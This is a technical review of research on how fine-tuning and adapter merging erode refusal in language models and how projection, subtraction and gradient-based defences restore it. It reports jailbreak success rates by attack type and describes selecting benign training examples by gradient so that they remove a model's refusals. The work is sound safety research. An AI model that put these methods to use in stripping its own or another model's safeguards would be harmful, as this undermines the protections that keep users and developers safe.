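|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | −3.0 | 0.4% | −5.5 |
| 0.5 | 13.4% | −1.9 | 0.6% | −5.1 |
| 1.0 | 47.2% | −0.1 | 4.2% | −3.1 |
| 1.5 | 89.0% | 2.1 | 40.2% | −0.4 |
| 2.0 | 99.0% | 4.6 | 89.2% | 2.1 |

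Kasliwal and colleagues describe the jump in refusals of harmless requests after α = 1 as a cliff. Much of it comes from the S-shaped relation between scores and rates, since the log-odds rise fairly steadily from α = 0.5 onwards, though not in exact proportion to α. For refusals of harmful requests, extrapolating the log-odds from the first step predicts a rate of 61% at α = 1.5, and extrapolating the rate predicts 31%, but the actual rate was 89%. The sweep supports using linear reasoning to predict the direction of the change and the order of the strengths, but only roughly the size of the change.

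Superposition predicts the result of another of their comparisons less well. If effects add, subtracting an update that teaches compliance should produce more refusals than the refusal-trained update alone, or at least no fewer. But Gemma-3-4B refused 57.0% of harmless requests when the researchers trained it only to refuse requests about crime, and 2.2% when they applied the difference update at α = 1. The LoRA settings may not have been identical, so this isn't a clean test.

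An update for one category can also strongly affect refusal of other kinds of prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the crime update raised refusal of a set of mostly legal-advice prompts from 65% to 100%. Kasliwal and colleagues combined the sexual-content and health updates on Gemma-3-4B, neuron by neuron instead of by plain addition. The combined update refused somewhat fewer harmful requests than each update did in its own category (82.2% instead of 88.2%, and 39.6% instead of 53.0%). It also cut refusals of harmless requests from about 6% to 1.6%.

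Comparing these refusal rates with Bhardwaj and colleagues' harmfulness rates requires care, because a model can become safer by one measure and less safe by the other. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) tracked Llama models during fine-tuning on Alpaca and found that they generally complied with more requests than they gave responses a judge rated as harmful. In the model with one billion weights, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth passes through the data while compliance rose overall.

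### Subtracting a control update

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, use subtraction to isolate the part of an update that carries values. They had Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, write about 18,000 documents based on the company's published principles for its models. These were advice conversations and stories about AI characters who behave well, with no harmful requests, and Lowet and Kurzeja trained a LoRA on them. Such a LoRA also learns the documents' tone and format, and ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusal by itself. So they produced a matching control set from a handbook about careful work, which says nothing about values, and trained another LoRA on that. The constitutional adapter is the difference

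ΔW = B_C A_C − B_K A_K,

where C stands for the constitution and K for the control. They store the factors side by side, so the subtraction is exact.

The published results allow a test of superposition. If effects add and scale, subtracting the control update should change the log-odds of a successful attack by the constitution's effect minus the control's. The table gives attack success rates on Qwen3.5-4B, averaged over three training runs. The predictions are a calculation from these averages, not Lowet and Kurzeja's own:

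| Attack | No adapter | Control | Constitution | Difference, predicted | Difference, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request in the past tense | 35.2% | 14.3% | 4.7% | 13.9% | 12.8% |
| Request posed as code | 24.7% | 34.5% | 2.2% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Request inside a benign task | 23.6% | 46.1% | 2.4% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| Fixed jailbreak templates | 56.0% | 95.6% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Best of 75 random variations | 76.1% | 91.0% | 26.3% | 10.1% | 13.0% |
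| Refinement by another model | 44.3% | 98.8% | 19.0% | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| Crescendo (several turns) | 99.2% | 98.0% | 88.6% | 95.2% | 75.3% |
| ActorAttack (several turns) | 95.0% | 89.4% | 77.0% | 88.3% | 58.8% |

For single-message attacks, the predictions are within about three points of the measured rates. Several of these were easy to predict because the constitution LoRA alone had already brought the rate close to zero. The past-tense attack is a more informative test. The control LoRA happened to help against it, and subtracting that LoRA weakened the defence by about the predicted amount. For attacks spread over several turns, the predictions fail and even get the ranking wrong. Subtracting the control LoRA should have weakened the constitution LoRA's defence but made it much stronger.

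The control LoRA also violates scaling. At full strength it weakened the model's defences overall, so at strength −1 it should have strengthened them, but Lowet and Kurzeja found that it weakened them there too. Their explanation is that the control and constitution updates both move the model away from its usual way of writing, and that subtracting one from the other cancels the shift.

This fits the quadratic account of safety loss, in which moving the weights either way along a direction reduces safety by the same amount. Suppose the values content of the constitution update improves safety by 5, and the style shift lowers it by 2 whether it is added or subtracted. The constitution update then scores +3, and the control, added or subtracted, scores −2. Summing the separate effects of the constitution update and the reversed control gives a predicted score of +1. But subtracting the control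 from the constitution update cancels the style shift, so the combined update scores +5.

Lowet and Kurzeja also varied the strength of the difference from 0.5 to 1.25. They found a smooth trade-off, in which better defence came with more refusals of harmless requests. That makes the ranking of strengths predictable, but the increase in refusals varied a lot between training runs. At full strength, compliance with one set of harmless requests fell by 7, 16 and 35 points in the three runs. Subtracting the control did not remove every side effect. Accuracy on a coding test still fell by around 21 points, compared with 24 for the constitution LoRA alone.

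### Merging adapters for maths and code

Besides purpose-built safety vectors, people merge fine-tunes that strangers trained for unrelated tasks. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) studied such merges using public LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It measured maths and code instead of refusal, but it reports the effect of each adapter on its own, which is needed to test superposition.

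Four adapters, for maths, code, general language tasks and medicine, passed checks that each had been made for exactly that model and that its update wasn't close to zero. Adding all four at full strength reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 0.707 to 0.603, and on HumanEval, a programming test, from 0.628 to 0.445.

On GSM8K, the separate effects were −4.7 points for maths, −2.2 for code, −5.3 for general language and +1.6 for medicine. They sum to −10.6, almost exactly the −10.5 that Aharon and colleagues measured for the merge. This match is probably partly luck, because each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Linear reasoning also predicts that halving every update should halve the loss, to about 5 points, but the measured loss was only 0.2. The individual effects also changed when the researchers merged the adapters one at a time. Added to a model that already contained other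 adapters, the general language adapter lowered accuracy by 2.2 points instead of 5.3, and the medical one lowered it by 1.4 instead of raising it. The separate effects correctly predicted that the merge would lower accuracy, but the failure at half strength is a reason not to rely on them for the size of the drop.

A defective adapter can make merging look much more harmful than it is. In a rerun, the four sound adapters lowered GSM8K accuracy by 9.2 points. Replacing two of them with adapters that had failed the checks increased the drop to 21.7 points. One replacement's update was too small to have any effect. The other, trained on Llama-3 instead of Llama-3.1, accounted for essentially all of the extra drop. An update's effect on one model may not carry over to another, even a closely related one.

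Such mismatches are easy to miss. The mismatched adapter looked normal when Aharon and colleagues compared next-token predictions on ten short prompts. They also sampled 80 public adapters for two popular models, and only six passed both checks. Many of the others would presumably work on the model their creators had used.

### Refusal after merging

Merging can remove refusals, or preserve them while something else is lost. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Hammoud and colleagues that merging one misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety. Choudhary and colleagues measured refusal before and after merging two safety-related fine-tunes of Gemma-3-1B-IT. One was trained to refuse harmful requests disguised as jailbreaks, and the other to rate medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm.

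| Model | Jailbreaks refused | Harm rated correctly | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.7% | 0.3% | 92.9% |
| Refusal fine-tune | 88.0% | 0.8% | 73.8% |
| Rating fine-tune | 0.8% | 77.0% | 100.0% |
| Average of the two | 81.1% | 12.7% | 81.0% |

Three other merging methods gave refusal rates between 81.2% and 85.3%, and rating accuracy of 12.9% at most.

The averaged model is midway between the two fine-tunes, so if rates changed linearly, it would score 44.4% for refusal and 38.9% for rating. Averaging log-odds instead gives 14% for rating, close to the measured value, but 20% for refusal, even further from the measured 81.1%. Neither method predicts both scores. The two updates had a cosine similarity of 0.011, so this is another case where nearly orthogonal updates interfered.

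Choudhary and colleagues attribute the outcome to the size of the updates. The refusal fine-tune used 262,000 examples, compared with about 9,000 for rating, and its update was four to five times as large in every layer. This suggests that the behaviour with the larger update survives merging. To test this, they retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples. With three of the four merging methods, rating accuracy still didn't exceed 10.5%. With the fourth, which discards random parts of each update before merging, accuracy rose to 20.0%, but refusal dropped to 29.2%. The relative size of the updates evidently matters, but it doesn't explain the whole result.

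The answer format may explain some of the rest. Guessing among four levels would be right about a quarter of the time, so accuracies of 0.3% or 12.7% suggest that those models often gave no valid rating. The rating fine-tune may have refused only 0.8% of jailbreaks because it answered them with a harm level. If merging disrupted this response pattern, the model would have gone back to refusing, and its rating score would have fallen sharply even if it could still distinguish levels of harm.

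## Removing the unsafe part of an update by projection

Adding a safety vector can make up for lost refusals without locating the part of the fine-tuning update that removed them. Projection requires the stronger assumption that safety depends on certain directions in weight space. It splits the update into the sum of a part along those directions and a part perpendicular to them, then discards one. If this assumption is right, the model keeps both its new skill and its refusals.

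### How projection works

Take a model with two weights, a supposed safety direction v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and an update Δ = (2, 1). The part of Δ along v is

(v·Δ)v = 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6),

and the remainder, (0.8, −0.6), is at right angles to v. The two parts carry 80% and 20% of the squared length of Δ.

Whether deleting the part along v protects refusal depends on the gradient of the refusal margin. If the gradient is −v, only that part weakens refusal, and deleting it removes all the damage to first order. If the gradient is (−1, 0), the full update lowers the margin by 2, and the update left after the deletion still lowers it by 0.8. If the gradient is +v, the part along v strengthens refusal, so deleting it makes the model less safe than fine-tuning alone.

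Projection can also reduce task performance. Suppose a training step follows the task gradient, whose cosine with v is c. Deleting the part along v removes a fraction c² of the step's first-order reduction in the task loss. This fraction is 1% if c is 0.1 and about half if c is 0.7. Projection therefore preserves most of the task improvement only if the task and safety depend on mostly different directions.

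For a weight matrix, researchers usually choose k perpendicular directions in the layer's output space and make them the columns of a matrix U. With P = UUᵀ, the update splits into

ΔW = PΔW + (I − P)ΔW.

PΔW contains every change to the layer's output along the chosen directions, whatever the input.

### Evidence that safety depends on few weights

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) looked for safety-critical neurons and low-rank directions in aligned models. It found that removing a small region weakened alignment, which made small safety subspaces seem plausible. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) put that region at under 3% of the weights. But freezing the region during fine-tuning did not keep models safe, so fine-tuning must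 also be able to weaken refusal through other weights.

Orgad and colleagues found a much smaller set of weights that support harmful answers. For each weight W, they used −W ∂ℓ/∂W to estimate how much the loss ℓ on a harmful answer would rise if they set the weight to zero. They then zeroed the weights with the largest estimated rise, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. This changed 40,000 to 80,000 of the model's eight billion weights, or 0.0005% to 0.001%. Harmful answers fell sharply, even under jailbreaks, while most other abilities stayed largely intact. Zeroing a random set of weights of similar magnitude did not have this effect. The edited model also became more cautious and refused harmless questions about finance more often.

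This is good evidence that a few weights can matter a lot for harmful behaviour, but weaker evidence for projection, because setting a weight to zero differs from the small change fine-tuning makes. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also largely restored the model's ability to produce harmful answers.

### Safe LoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, took their subspace from the difference between two existing models. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's weights from the chat model's to get an alignment matrix V. The exact projection onto the output directions that V can reach is

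Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

Hsu and colleagues assume that an update becomes dangerous when it departs from the directions in which alignment training moved the model. In their method, Safe LoRA, they compare each layer's update ΔW after LoRA fine-tuning with ĈΔW, its projection onto the subspace of those directions. If the cosine between the two is below a threshold, they replace the update with its projection. Safe LoRA therefore keeps the part of the update inside the subspace, whereas some later defences delete that part.

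Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and had GPT-4 rate its answers to harmful requests from 1 (safest) to 5. The average rating was 1.18 with the exact projection and 1.055 with a faster approximation. The approximation also scored higher on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness marked out of 10 (6.34 against 5.96). After fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset, both versions were rated about 1.05 for harmfulness. Hsu and colleagues projected about 11% of the layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and needed to project up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They report that projection gave better results than two defences that mix safety examples into the training data.

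The formulas make it unclear why this works. If V is square and has full rank, its output directions span the whole space, so Ĉ is the identity matrix and the projection changes nothing. The fine-tuned attention matrices in Llama-2-7B-Chat are square, so the exact method can affect them only if V lacks full rank or numerical errors distort the inverse.

The faster approximation is C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the length of V. Doubling V doubles C, so C isn't a projection. It multiplies the part of an update along each singular direction of V by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is the matching singular value. Over d output directions, the average multiplier is ‖V‖/d. Chen and colleagues measured a total distance of 26 between the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Spread evenly over the model's roughly 200 matrices, that would give each a V of length about 2. With d = 4,096, the average multiplier would be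 0.0005. Safe LoRA may therefore work largely by deleting most of the update in the layers it selects. A simple test would be to delete those layers' updates entirely.

The choice of models used to compute V also seems to matter little. Hsu and colleagues got almost the same harmfulness scores when they replaced the base model with a chat model fine-tuned on harmful data. *SafeMERGE* (2025) reports that most projections for Qwen-2 stayed identical when the subspace came from a model tuned on 500 safety examples instead of the base model. All these weight differences may contain the same safety directions, but the results would also be similar if the method mostly shrinks the update.

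### Testing whether the subspaces are specific to safety

*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested whether subspaces of this kind separate safety from other learning in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-1B, and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. The subspaces were built from two kinds of update. The alignment update is the aligned model's weights minus the base model's, as in Safe LoRA. The safety update comes from fine-tuning the base model on safe answers from BeaverTails, so it should contain less general instruction-following than the alignment update does.

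A singular value decomposition lists the output directions in which an update changed a matrix, from the largest change to the smallest. Ponkshe and colleagues used the top k directions as their subspace, with k ranging from 1% to 99% of the matrix's maximum rank. As controls, they drew k directions at random from the same decomposition, or took the top k from a random matrix. All three subspaces contained about the same share of a fine-tuning update's squared length.

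In the first experiment, they fine-tuned one copy of each aligned model on 20,000 maths problems and another on 4,000 harmful answers. They then kept only the part of each update inside the subspace. The table gives results for k at 50% of the maximum, with the random matrix as the control. Accuracy is on GSM8K, and GPT-4o-mini rated harmfulness on AdvBench from 1 to 5:

| Model | Accuracy: no update | Top | Random | Full | Harm: no update | Top | Random | Full |
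|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 1.55 | 1.92 | 1.74 | 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 1.47 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 1.30 | 1.66 | 1.48 | 2.12 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 2.80 | 3.51 | 3.34 | 4.07 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.74 | 2.61 | 2.15 | 3.41 |

The top directions preserved more of both the maths skill and the harmfulness than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that changes along the top directions have large effects on behaviour in general, and amplify useful and harmful learning equally. The results support the first claim better than the second. On average, choosing the top directions over random ones added 24% of the full increase in harmfulness, but only 12% of the full gain in accuracy. This is only a hint that the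 directions matter more for harm, because the accuracies have just two decimals and the two scales aren't directly comparable.

The second experiment was closer to what a developer would face. Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture of 20% harmful answers and 80% maths, then deleted the part of the update inside the subspace. As they deleted more of it, harmfulness and accuracy fell together. Deleting the top directions, which were supposed to be the safety directions, reduced harmfulness at about the same rate as deleting random ones but hurt accuracy more.

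They also report scores for keeping only the top directions of the mixed update, and the results differ between models. With k at 50%, the top directions gave Llama-3.2-1B higher accuracy than random ones (0.25 compared with 0.22) and lower harmfulness (3.05 compared with 3.19). For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was 0.75 either way, but the top directions gave higher harmfulness (1.60 compared with 1.48). Some entries need checking, because the harmfulness scores for Llama-2-7B with random directions (1.91 at 25% and 2.15 at 50%) are identical to those for the purely harmful update.

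The third experiment looked for a safety subspace without assuming that the alignment update would reveal it. If safety had its own subspace, updates that strengthen refusal and updates that weaken it should both use it. Ponkshe and colleagues measured the overlap between the dominant directions of two updates as

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂),

where the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are k₁ and k₂ perpendicular directions. The overlap is 1 if one subspace contains the other, and about max(k₁, k₂)/d for random subspaces of a d-dimensional space. Every pair overlapped more than chance would predict. But the most similar pair was the useful and harmful updates in the aligned models, and the useful and safety updates in the safety-tuned ones. The harmful update was never most similar to the alignment or safety update.

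This is evidence against a large subspace devoted to safety, but the measure could easily miss a small one. It compares the directions in which the weights moved most, while refusal may depend on a small movement in a direction where small changes have large effects. The useful and harmful updates also start from the same aligned weights, which could explain some of their similarity.

The fourth experiment applied the same measure to hidden activations. Ponkshe and colleagues gave the models 5,000 prompts from each of three sets, one of maths problems and two of harmful prompts. Activations from the two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with those from the maths problems. Ponkshe and colleagues accept other researchers' findings that single activation directions can strongly affect refusal, but they dispute the further claim that a stable subspace encodes safety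 alone and survives fine-tuning.

The weight-space results held when they used direct preference optimisation for safety training instead. Projecting single layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave no cleaner separation. In the two Qwen models they checked, MMLU scores barely changed under projection, and the models refused only 3% to 6% of harmless prompts. The results are therefore unlikely to come from broken models or indiscriminate refusal.

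### ASCENT: reducing only the harmful components

A projection removes every change along a direction, including those that would strengthen refusal. In *ASCENT*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduce only the components that a first-order prediction identifies as harmful. They define S(θ) as the model's average safety score on harmful requests. They score answers to 50 requests with Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier, and use the scores to estimate the gradient of S with respect to the model's weights.

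Let G be this gradient for one weight matrix, with singular value decomposition G = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. The component of a fine-tuning update along the i-th term is cᵢ = uᵢᵀΔWvᵢ, and its first-order effect on safety is σᵢcᵢ. Since σᵢ is never negative, the sign of cᵢ gives the predicted direction of the change. ASCENT uses the 32 largest terms and leaves cᵢ alone if it is positive. If cᵢ is negative, ASCENT replaces it with

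cᵢ / (1 + λwᵢ²), where wᵢ = σᵢ / √(Σⱼ σⱼ²).

Suppose two terms have σ = 3 and 4, and the update's corresponding components are 1 and −1. Its predicted effect on safety is 3 − 4 = −1. With λ = 1, the harmful component shrinks from −1 to −0.61, and the predicted effect becomes +0.56. Deleting both components would make the predicted effect zero.

Every 16 training steps, ASCENT also recomputes G and adds a small update that should raise S as much as possible for an update of its length and rank. This calibration step resembles adding a safety vector, except that the vector comes from the current gradient.

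Qi, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 7 to 30 billion weights on four harmless tasks. They compared ASCENT with Safe LoRA and three other defences. SaLoRA adds a fixed safety module to LoRA, and SPA freezes the weights that matter most for safety. GuardSpace, from *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025), restricts updates to a fixed subspace meant to protect responses to harmful prompts. These are the attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 200 jailbreak prompts:

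| Method | SAMSum | AG News | GSM8K | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 24.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.5% | 39.0% | 29.0% | 31.5% |
| Safe LoRA | 28.0% | 33.5% | 26.5% | 28.0% |
| SaLoRA | 33.0% | 38.0% | 28.0% | 29.5% |
| GuardSpace | 31.5% | 37.0% | 24.5% | 28.0% |
| SPA | 31.0% | 35.5% | 25.0% | 28.5% |
| Calibration steps only | 19.5% | 20.0% | 18.0% | 18.5% |
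| ASCENT | 9.0% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 5.5% |

ASCENT had the lowest attack success rate and the best task score in all 16 combinations of model and task. On this Llama model, the four other defences lowered the attack success rate by only 1 to 5 points on average compared with ordinary fine-tuning. These small reductions fit Ponkshe and colleagues' doubts about fixed subspaces. GuardSpace did better on Gemma-3-12B, where its rate stayed within 1.5 points of the original model's on every task.

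The calibration steps explain part of ASCENT's advantage. On the two models with this comparison, calibration without the penalty lowered attack success by 13.6 points on average relative to ordinary fine-tuning, and lowered task scores by 6.6. Adding the penalty lowered attack success by 24.4 points and raised task scores by 0.9.

The penalty seems too weak to have this large an effect. Qi, Wang and colleagues set λ to 1, and the squares of the 32 weights wᵢ sum to 1, so the penalty can reduce a harmful component by at most half. If the weights were equal, it would reduce each component by only 3%. The researchers do not report how much of the update the penalty removed, or whether the safer models refused more harmless requests.

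They did test the first-order predictions directly. At several points in training, they moved the weights along the calibration direction, its reverse, and random combinations of the 32 components. They then compared the predicted change in safety with the change on 100 new requests, as measured by the classifier and by GPT-4o:

| Length of move | Correlation: classifier | Correlation: GPT-4o | Correct direction: classifier | Correct direction: GPT-4o |
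|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a calibration step | 0.96 | 0.90 | 97.4% | 94.1% |
| Half a step | 0.95 | 0.88 | 96.2% | 92.8% |
| One step | 0.92 | 0.84 | 94.3% | 90.6% |
| Two steps | 0.77 | 0.68 | 85.7% | 80.9% |

This is strong evidence that the estimated safety gradient predicts the direction and ranking of effects over short moves. It is weaker evidence about their size, because a correlation can be high even if every prediction is off by the same factor. Each calibration step has length 0.02 per weight matrix, or about 0.3 over the 224 matrices in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Predictions were noticeably worse at twice that length. One step is about as long as the shorter of Chen and colleagues' two Alpaca updates, and a tenth as long as the other. The test also used only the directions in which the gradient is strongest, so it doesn't establish how well the gradient predicts the effect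 of an ordinary fine-tuning update.

### RefusalGuard: constraining activations instead of weights

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, apply the constraint to hidden activations. They freeze the model's weights and train small modules that edit the activations at selected layers. Before training, they find a few activation directions that control refusal in the aligned model. If P projects onto those directions and δ is the edit to an activation, the training loss is

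task loss + λ‖Pδ‖², averaged over the edited positions and summed over layers.

The modules can change activations in all other directions. The penalty uses activations from the training data, so it protects refusal only if the modules change activations on harmful requests in a similar way.

After Asif and Mohammadi Amiri trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples, attack success on AdvBench was 70.5% with ordinary LoRA and 0.85% with RefusalGuard. It was 23.0% with Circuit Breaker and 12.0% with RepBend, which also act on activations. But RefusalGuard had the lowest GSM8K accuracy of the four, at 67.0% compared with 76.0% for LoRA.

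RefusalGuard reduced task performance less when the fine-tuning data was harmless. After training on GSM8K, attack success was 36.0% with LoRA and 3.5% with RefusalGuard, while accuracy was 81.0% and 79.3%, respectively. Training on medical questions or general instructions gave similar results. Without the original model's task scores, though, we can't tell how much of the new skill RefusalGuard preserved.

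Varying λ isolates the effect of the penalty, since everything else about the method stays the same:

| λ | Attack success | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 0.781 |
| 0.01 | 27% | 0.779 |
| 0.05 | 17% | 0.776 |
| 0.10 | 12% | 0.772 |
| 0.20 | 9% | 0.764 |
| 0.50 | 7% | 0.749 |

The original model's attack success rate was also 7%. The first small increases in λ restored most of the lost safety while barely reducing task performance. Ponkshe and colleagues did not find this kind of selective effect when they removed directions from weight updates.

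### Whether the findings conflict

These results are compatible because the researchers define the safety subspace differently. Ponkshe and colleagues use the directions in which earlier training moved the weights most. Suppose alignment training moved one weight by 3 to teach a chat format and another by 1 to teach refusal. The update's main direction would then mostly affect format, so projecting it out of a later update would mostly remove changes to format. ASCENT instead uses the gradient of a safety score, which would identify the second weight if refusal depended on it.

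The subspaces also differ greatly in size. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the smallest subspace that Ponkshe and colleagues tested has about 164,000 dimensions, because it combines 40 output directions with every input direction. ASCENT's has 32 dimensions. A much larger subspace is more likely to include directions that the task needs.

Ponkshe and colleagues' negative result therefore applies to subspaces taken from past updates, and their claim to have found no evidence for any linear safety subspace is broader than their experiments support. For any one prompt, the gradient of the refusal margin separates changes in refusal from other changes to first order. A projection defence works only if many prompts share roughly the same few directions and the model can learn the task without changing its weights along them.

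Those directions also have to stay valid during training. In ASCENT, the main safety directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with their earlier values after 16 training steps, but the similarity declined as training went on. Recalibrating every 24 steps instead of every 16 raised average attack success after training on AG News from 5.4% to 9.0%. This fits the argument that training can bend an update towards directions it initially avoided, and it is a reason to distrust subspaces computed once and kept fixed.

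### Projection also shrinks the update

A projection can make a model safer just by making the update smaller, even if it uses no information about safety. To first order, a random projection that keeps half of an update's squared length also keeps, on average, half of its effect. Scaling the whole update to the same length keeps 71% of the effect. In the two-opening example with a refusal margin of 6, suppose fine-tuning lowers the margin by 8, so that the model refuses 12% of the time. Scaling the update to 71% raises the refusal rate to 58%, and the random projection raises it to 88%.

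In Ponkshe and colleagues' controls, projection using random directions reduced the harmfulness score of Llama-2-7B from 3.41 to 2.15, compared with 1.74 for the aligned model. Researchers who report only the scores before and after projection could easily credit their safety subspace with an improvement that almost any projection would have produced.

Shrinkage can't explain ASCENT's results, because shrinking an update to zero only restores the original model, and ASCENT's attack success rates were well below the original model's. The extra safety must come from what the method adds.

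The evidence for RefusalGuard is less direct. By the end of training without the penalty, the part of the task-driven activation change inside the refusal subspace was 46% as long as the whole change. That subspace has four of 4,096 dimensions, so chance would give about 3%. Deleting that part would shorten the whole change by only 11%, which seems too little to explain a drop in attack success from 41% to 7%. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri did not compare the refusal subspace with another of the same size. A random subspace would be too easy a control because it would contain almost none of the change. A fairer comparison would penalise four other directions that contain as much of the change as the refusal subspace does.

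## Forecasting safety effects from gradients

In the ASCENT experiments, the gradient of a safety score predicted how short moves in weight space would change safety. The same gradient could help forecast, before fine-tuning starts, which training examples will weaken refusal. A developer could then leave those examples out instead of repairing the model afterwards.

### The forecast for one example

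Let S(θ) be a safety score, such as the average refusal margin on a set of harmful requests, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss on a training example z. One step of gradient descent on z changes the weights by −η∇ℓ(z; θ), so to first order

ΔS ≈ −η ∇S(θ)·∇ℓ(z; θ).

The one-step kernel argument also applies when the output is a safety score S. Suppose ∇S = (1, 2) and the learning rate η is 0.01. An example with loss gradient (2, −2) has an inner product of −2 with ∇S, so a step on it should raise S by 0.02. An example with loss gradient (1, 1) has an inner product of 3, so a step on it should lower S by 0.03.

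Adding up these forecasts over a whole training run again assumes that the gradients stay constant, and also that the optimiser is plain gradient descent. Ranking examples requires less accuracy, since errors matter only if they change the order.

### Ranking benign examples

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, tested such a ranking on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They took benign examples from Alpaca and Dolly and scored each by how closely the direction of its gradient matched that of harmful answers. A second version of the score subtracted the match with safe answers to the same harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the model on the 100 highest-scoring examples, the 100 lowest-scoring, or 100 random ones. The table gives harmful compliance on the 520 AdvBench requests, averaged over five runs:

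| 100 training examples | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| Highest match with harmful answers | 46.6% | 4.9% |
| Lowest match with harmful answers | 53.1% | 47.9% |
| Highest match with harmful minus safe answers | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Lowest match with harmful minus safe answers | 3.8% | 17.5% |

The original model complied with none of the requests. Training on 100 openly harmful examples raised the compliance rate to 65.8%, and training on the 100 Alpaca examples with the highest harmful-minus-safe scores raised it about as much.

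Scoring examples only by their match with harmful answers put the subsets in the wrong order on both datasets. He and colleagues suspect that this score misses a confounding factor. One possibility, based on the first-order formula, is the effect on refusals. An example that matches harmful answers is predicted to make them more likely, but it may make refusals more likely too. Suppose one example raises the log-probability of a harmful answer by 2 and that of a refusal by 3, while another raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. The first example looks worse on the harmful answer alone, but it widens the refusal margin by 1, whereas the second narrows it by 2. Subtracting the match with safe answers turns the score into a rough forecast of how the margin will change.

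Even the better score did not rank everything correctly. On Dolly, the lowest-scoring examples did more damage on average than random ones, though results varied a lot between runs. The score also ignores gradient length, so it can't forecast the size of the damage.

The paper's headline figure of over 70% harmful compliance comes from a different ranking, based on the similarity of hidden states instead of gradients. That ranking reached 71.0% on Alpaca but only 31.8% on Dolly. It failed on GSM8K, where the examples it rated most dangerous led to 18.3% harmful compliance and those it rated safest led to 47.3%. The gradient ranking worked on GSM8K, where the highest-scoring examples led to 53.4% harmful compliance, random ones to 41.0% and the lowest-scoring to 19.4%. Accuracy on maths problems was 21.0%, 21.0% and 19.2% respectively, so a developer who used the lowest-scoring examples instead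 of random ones could avoid about half the harm with little or no loss of accuracy.

The 41.0% from random GSM8K examples is much higher than the 13.0% from random Alpaca examples. Cao and colleagues found the opposite order with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose refusals survived GSM8K but not Alpaca. A dataset's effect on refusal therefore isn't a fixed property of the data. At the level of individual examples, though, the ranking carried over to other models to some extent. He and colleagues fine-tuned three more models on the Alpaca examples they had chosen using Llama-2-7B-Chat's gradients:

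| Model | Random | Chosen by gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13.0% | 66.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 28.8% | 61.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 25.9% | 43.3% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 34.2% | 48.8% |

The chosen examples did more damage than random ones every time, but the difference shrank from 54 points to 15. The gradients must therefore reflect both properties that different models share and properties specific to the model they came from.

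The ranking may also depend on the training method. Springer and colleagues, who proposed the Alignment Instability Condition, found that a similar selection of Alpaca examples did more harm than random examples under full fine-tuning, but not always with LoRA.

### When low-scoring examples break safety too

Guo and colleagues argue that gradient conflict, meaning a benign example's pull towards harmful answers, isn't the main reason that benign fine-tuning weakens refusal. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each in its original version and in versions with extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. They trained all the weights on Alpaca or Dolly and measured harmful compliance on Qi and colleagues' 330 requests:

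| Starting model | Before | 100 from Alpaca | 5,000 from Alpaca | 100 from Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 66.9% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 64.5% |
| Qwen, original | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 67.8% |

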